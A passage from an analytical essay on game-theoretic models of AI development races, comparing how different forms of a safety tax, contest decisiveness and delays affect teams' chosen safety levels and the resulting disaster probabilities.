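| Decisiveness m | Linear drag | Constant percentage loss | Proportional delay | Budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
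| 3 | 20% | 4% | 0% | 43% |
| 4 | 33% | 28% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% | 33% | 56% |
| 6 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 67% | 71% | 75% | 71% |

At m = 4, a tax that halves performance produces a one in three chance of disaster if it acts as a drag, and no chance if it acts as a proportional delay. To see why, suppose both teams are fully safe, each with a performance of 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.5, and one team cuts its safety to 0.9.

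| Form of the tax | Its new performance | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drag | 0.550 | 59.4% | 0.535 |
| Constant percentage loss | 0.536 | 56.9% | 0.512 |
| Proportional delay | 0.526 | 55.1% | 0.496 |

The cut is beneficial under the first two forms but not under a proportional delay. All three curves start at a performance of 1 and end at 0.5, but they fall at different rates in between. With the drag, the first tenth of safety lowers performance by 5% and the last tenth by 9%. With the delay, the first tenth lowers it by 9% and the last by 5%, because an extra month matters less to a longer project. With a constant percentage loss, each tenth lowers performance by 7%.

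The delay loses its advantage in very decisive races, and above m = 6 it is more dangerous than the drag. Teams in these races choose little safety, and the delay causes the steepest percentage loss at low levels of safety.

The budget split is the most dangerous form in most rows, mainly because full safety takes the whole budget. If full safety took three quarters of the budget, performance would be (1 − 0.75s)^0.5, and full safety would halve performance, as it does in the other forms. The disaster probability would then be 24% at m = 3, 33% at m = 4 and 47% at m = 6, close to the probabilities under the drag.

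### The largest tax that teams pay in full

Whether full safety is an equilibrium depends on the elasticity at s = 1. For a linear drag, teams choose full safety if

τ ≤ n / (n + me(n − 1))

This threshold differs from the μ/(en) of the 2013 model because luck instead of uncertainty about capabilities now softens the competition. The table shows the largest performance loss that two teams will accept for full safety. Its last column uses a budget split with β = 0.5 in which full safety takes only part of the budget.

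| me | Linear drag | Constant percentage loss | Proportional delay | Partial budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 86% | Any | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | Any | 42% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% | 67% | 35% |
| 4 | 33% | 39% | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 17% | 18% | 20% | 15% |

The form of the tax matters most when the tax is large, so the columns are far apart at the top and close together at the bottom. When full safety lowers performance by only 5%, the form hardly matters. Two teams then choose full safety up to me = 38 with a drag, 39 with a constant percentage loss and 40 with a delay.

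Teams can remain fully safe under a proportional delay of any size when me is at most 2. However long the safe project takes, cutting safety by 1% shortens it by less than 1%. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by less than m/2 percent, and the extra victories are worth less than the lost safety. With n teams, the limit on me is n/(n − 1), which is always above 1. In a plain race between hazard rates, where m = 1, any number of teams would therefore accept any proportional delay.

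A small increase in me can remove this protection. Suppose full safety makes a project take 21 times as long. At me = 2, both teams choose full safety, but at me = 2.2 they choose s = 0.5, and the disaster probability rises from zero to 50%. Discounting would also weaken the result, because teams would then lose something by waiting even if they won. In the short races of Han and colleagues, the faster team always wins, however slight its speed advantage.

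As in the 2013 model, squaring s in the tax halves a threshold. If performance is 1 − 0.5s², two teams choose full safety only up to me = 1, instead of me = 2. But at m = 10 and e = 1, the disaster probability is 57% instead of 67%, because the first increases in safety reduce performance only slightly, so teams choose more safety.

### Why a budget split can rule out full safety

In the simple budget split, no team chooses full safety. As s approaches 1, almost nothing remains for performance, so moving a little money back raises performance by a very large percentage. The disaster probability is βme/(βme + 2), which is above zero for any positive β, m and e.

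The effect of reducing the performance lost to safety therefore depends on the form of the tax. At m = 4 and e = 1, cutting the loss from full safety from 50% to 25% removes all the danger under a drag or a constant percentage loss. In the simple budget split, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the danger only from 50% to 33%.

The danger also depends on how much safety the spending buys. So far, each percent of the budget has bought one percentage point of safety. Jensen and colleagues instead use a power law for the odds of safety. Suppose a team spends a share x of a fixed budget on safety and the rest on performance. Its odds of safety are 9√x and its performance is √(1 − x). The example assumes, for simplicity, that better performance does not make the system harder to secure. Spending everything on safety would give odds of 9, or s = 0.9.

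| Decisiveness m | Share spent on safety | Danger with the power law | Danger with one point of safety per percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 6% | 31% | 71% |

Under the power law, the first units of spending add a lot of safety. At m = 4, each team spends a ninth of its budget on safety, gives up 6% of its performance and is 75% safe. A tenfold increase in decisiveness raises the danger by 13 percentage points, compared with 51 points when returns to safety spending are constant. The performance function alone therefore doesn't determine how dangerous a budget split is.

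### Taxes that shrink as capability grows

With the additive tax of the 2013 model, p = c − τs, two equal teams choose full safety if

c ≥ τ(1 + me/2)

For a given τ, an additive tax, p = c − τs, becomes relatively smaller as capability grows. Let τ = 0.5, m = 4 and e = 1. At c = 1, the additive tax is the same as a proportional tax, p = c(1 − τs), and the disaster probability is 33%. Under the additive tax, this probability falls to 17% at c = 1.25 and to zero at c = 1.5. Under the proportional tax, it stays at 33% however capable both teams become, because c cancels out of the elasticity.

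The form of the tax also matters when the teams are unequal. Suppose the leader has c = 2 and the follower has c = 1, and both know it. With the proportional tax, the leader is fully safe and wins 76% of the time, while the follower chooses s = 0.50, so the disaster probability is 12%. With the additive tax, the leader is again fully safe, but safety takes a quarter of its capability instead of half, so it wins 93% of the time. The follower cuts its safety to 0.42, but it wins so much less often that the disaster probability falls to 4%.

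This contrast between additive and proportional taxes depends on the ratio formula for victory. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that, under the ratio formula, multiplying every competitor's effort by the same number leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Under the logistic formula, adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves those chances unchanged. The logistic formula becomes the ratio formula if effort is measured on a logarithmic scale.

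An additive tax in a logistic contest is therefore a constant percentage loss in disguise:

exp(m(c − τs)) = exp(mc) · exp(−mτs)

For equal teams, the first factor cancels out, so growth in capability does not reduce the effect of the tax. Emery-Xu et al. and Roussel et al. both subtract safety inside a logistic contest. In their models, doubling both teams' capability makes the race safer only if it also widens the gap between them.

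Whether a tax looks additive or proportional can also depend on how capability is measured. Suppose safety sets a developer back by one doubling of computing power. This subtracts one from capability if capability is the number of doublings, but halves it if capability is the computing power itself. A modeller has to know which scale determines victory before deciding whether progress will dilute a tax. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that combines the two kinds of invariance and includes the ratio and logistic formulas as special cases, so modellers are not limited to those two.

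The conversion also lets us compare the strength of competition across papers. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, full safety subtracts one unit from performance. At a logistic decisiveness of 5, this has the same effect as halving performance in a ratio contest with m = 7.2. At a decisiveness of 10, which Roussel and colleagues use in their first example, the equivalent is m = 14.4. In that example, a state that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If full safety instead halved performance at a constant percentage rate and m were 4, the same cut would raise it only to 60%. Much of the pressure to race in that example therefore comes from the assumed decisiveness of the contest.

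### Delays measured in months

A delay can also be a fixed number of months instead of a share of the project. In Gan's logistic contest between arrival dates, such a delay is again a constant percentage loss if safety rises in proportion to it. If full safety takes D extra months, teams choose it if

D ≤ n / (me(n − 1))

where m is now measured per month. Gan uses three labs and m = 0.075. The commercial prize in Gan's baseline is worth three times the business that each lab keeps if it loses, so a loser gets a quarter of what the winner gets, which corresponds to e = 0.75. With these values and only the winner able to cause a disaster, the labs would accept a delay of up to 27 months. If full safety took 40 months, they would stop at s = 0.67.

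The labs in Gan's model behave differently because the amount of danger removed by each month of delay varies, and because any lab can cause a disaster, not only the winner. The equilibrium conditions are still similar, since each team's incentive to race is proportional to m(n − 1)/n in both models. But extra rivals matter more in Gan's model because each lab takes only 1/n of the danger into account. Racing labs stop slowing when the value of a month is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The probability of disaster is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

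Changing decisiveness (m) has a similarly large effect in Gan's model. When m is halved, the labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research, take 29 months to finish and face a 49% probability of disaster. When m is doubled, they put 95% into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% probability. Doubling m changes the probability less from its original 75% than halving m does, partly because 5% of computing power goes to safety and labs cannot put more than the remaining 95% into research.

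Safety that improves with waiting leads to yet another form. In Tan's formula, reaching safety s takes ln(1/(1 − s))/λ years. If a logistic contest between launch dates determines the winner, a team's strength in the contest is proportional to

(1 − s)^(m/λ)

This is the simple budget split with time in place of money. Full safety would take forever, so no team chooses it. Suppose two teams with e = 1 commit to launch dates, deployment costs nothing, and m is 0.9 per year (Gan's value, converted from months). At λ = 0.2, they launch after 1.8 years with a 69% probability of disaster, compared with 1.2 years and 31% at λ = 1.

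Faster learning therefore makes this race safer. In the earlier example of Tan's model, it only made rivals deploy sooner, always at s = 20%. The results differ because of the rule for winning: a one-week lead decides the race in Tan's model but adds less than one percentage point to a team's chance of winning in the logistic contest.

### Which forms and contests are realistic?

Jia and colleagues review several ways to justify the ratio formula. In a patent race in which firms choose their spending once, the formula follows when the discount rate is close to zero and the hazard rate is proportional to spending raised to a power of at most 1. A contest in which firms run independent experiments and the best result wins gives a power of 1. If AI development worked like either of these, m would be at most 1. Teams would then accept a tax that halved performance, regardless of how many teams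 there were and whether the tax was a drag, a constant percentage loss or a proportional delay. Two teams with the simple budget split would still face a 20% disaster probability at m = 1.

Higher values of m need a different justification. In a model Jia and colleagues describe, each competitor's performance is its effort multiplied by random luck. The less luck varies, the higher m is, and m can take any positive value. The form of the tax matters most in the table's rows for m = 3 to m = 5, which therefore describe races with less luck than in these simple models of research. A few very similar labs scaling up a known method might fit that description, but the formula alone doesn't show that they do.

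Gan comes closest to testing different assumptions about the safety technology, by varying the share of the danger that comes from state hazard (the danger of having a system in use) and refitting the model each time. When that share is a quarter, half or three quarters, the disaster probability under a common rule is 4.6%, 5.8% or 7.0%. The racing probability stays at 75% because Gan fits the model to that figure. The tests all use the same formula for how computing power turns into capability, and Gan notes that they "do not exhaust alternative safety technologies". Jensen and colleagues also vary the numbers inside one pair of power laws without replacing them. Fudenberg and Koh's more general functional forms concern restraint over time, not a safety tax.

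Evidence about the total performance lost to full safety would not settle which form is right, since that total is the same for the first three forms in the example. A developer would also need to know how much performance it loses from the last few precautions compared with the first few. Testing a system with all its precautions, and again without the one that reduces performance most, would give some information about the elasticity near the developer's current safety level. The elasticity depends on both the change in performance, which is fairly easy to measure in such tests, and the change in the probability of disaster, which is much harder to measure.
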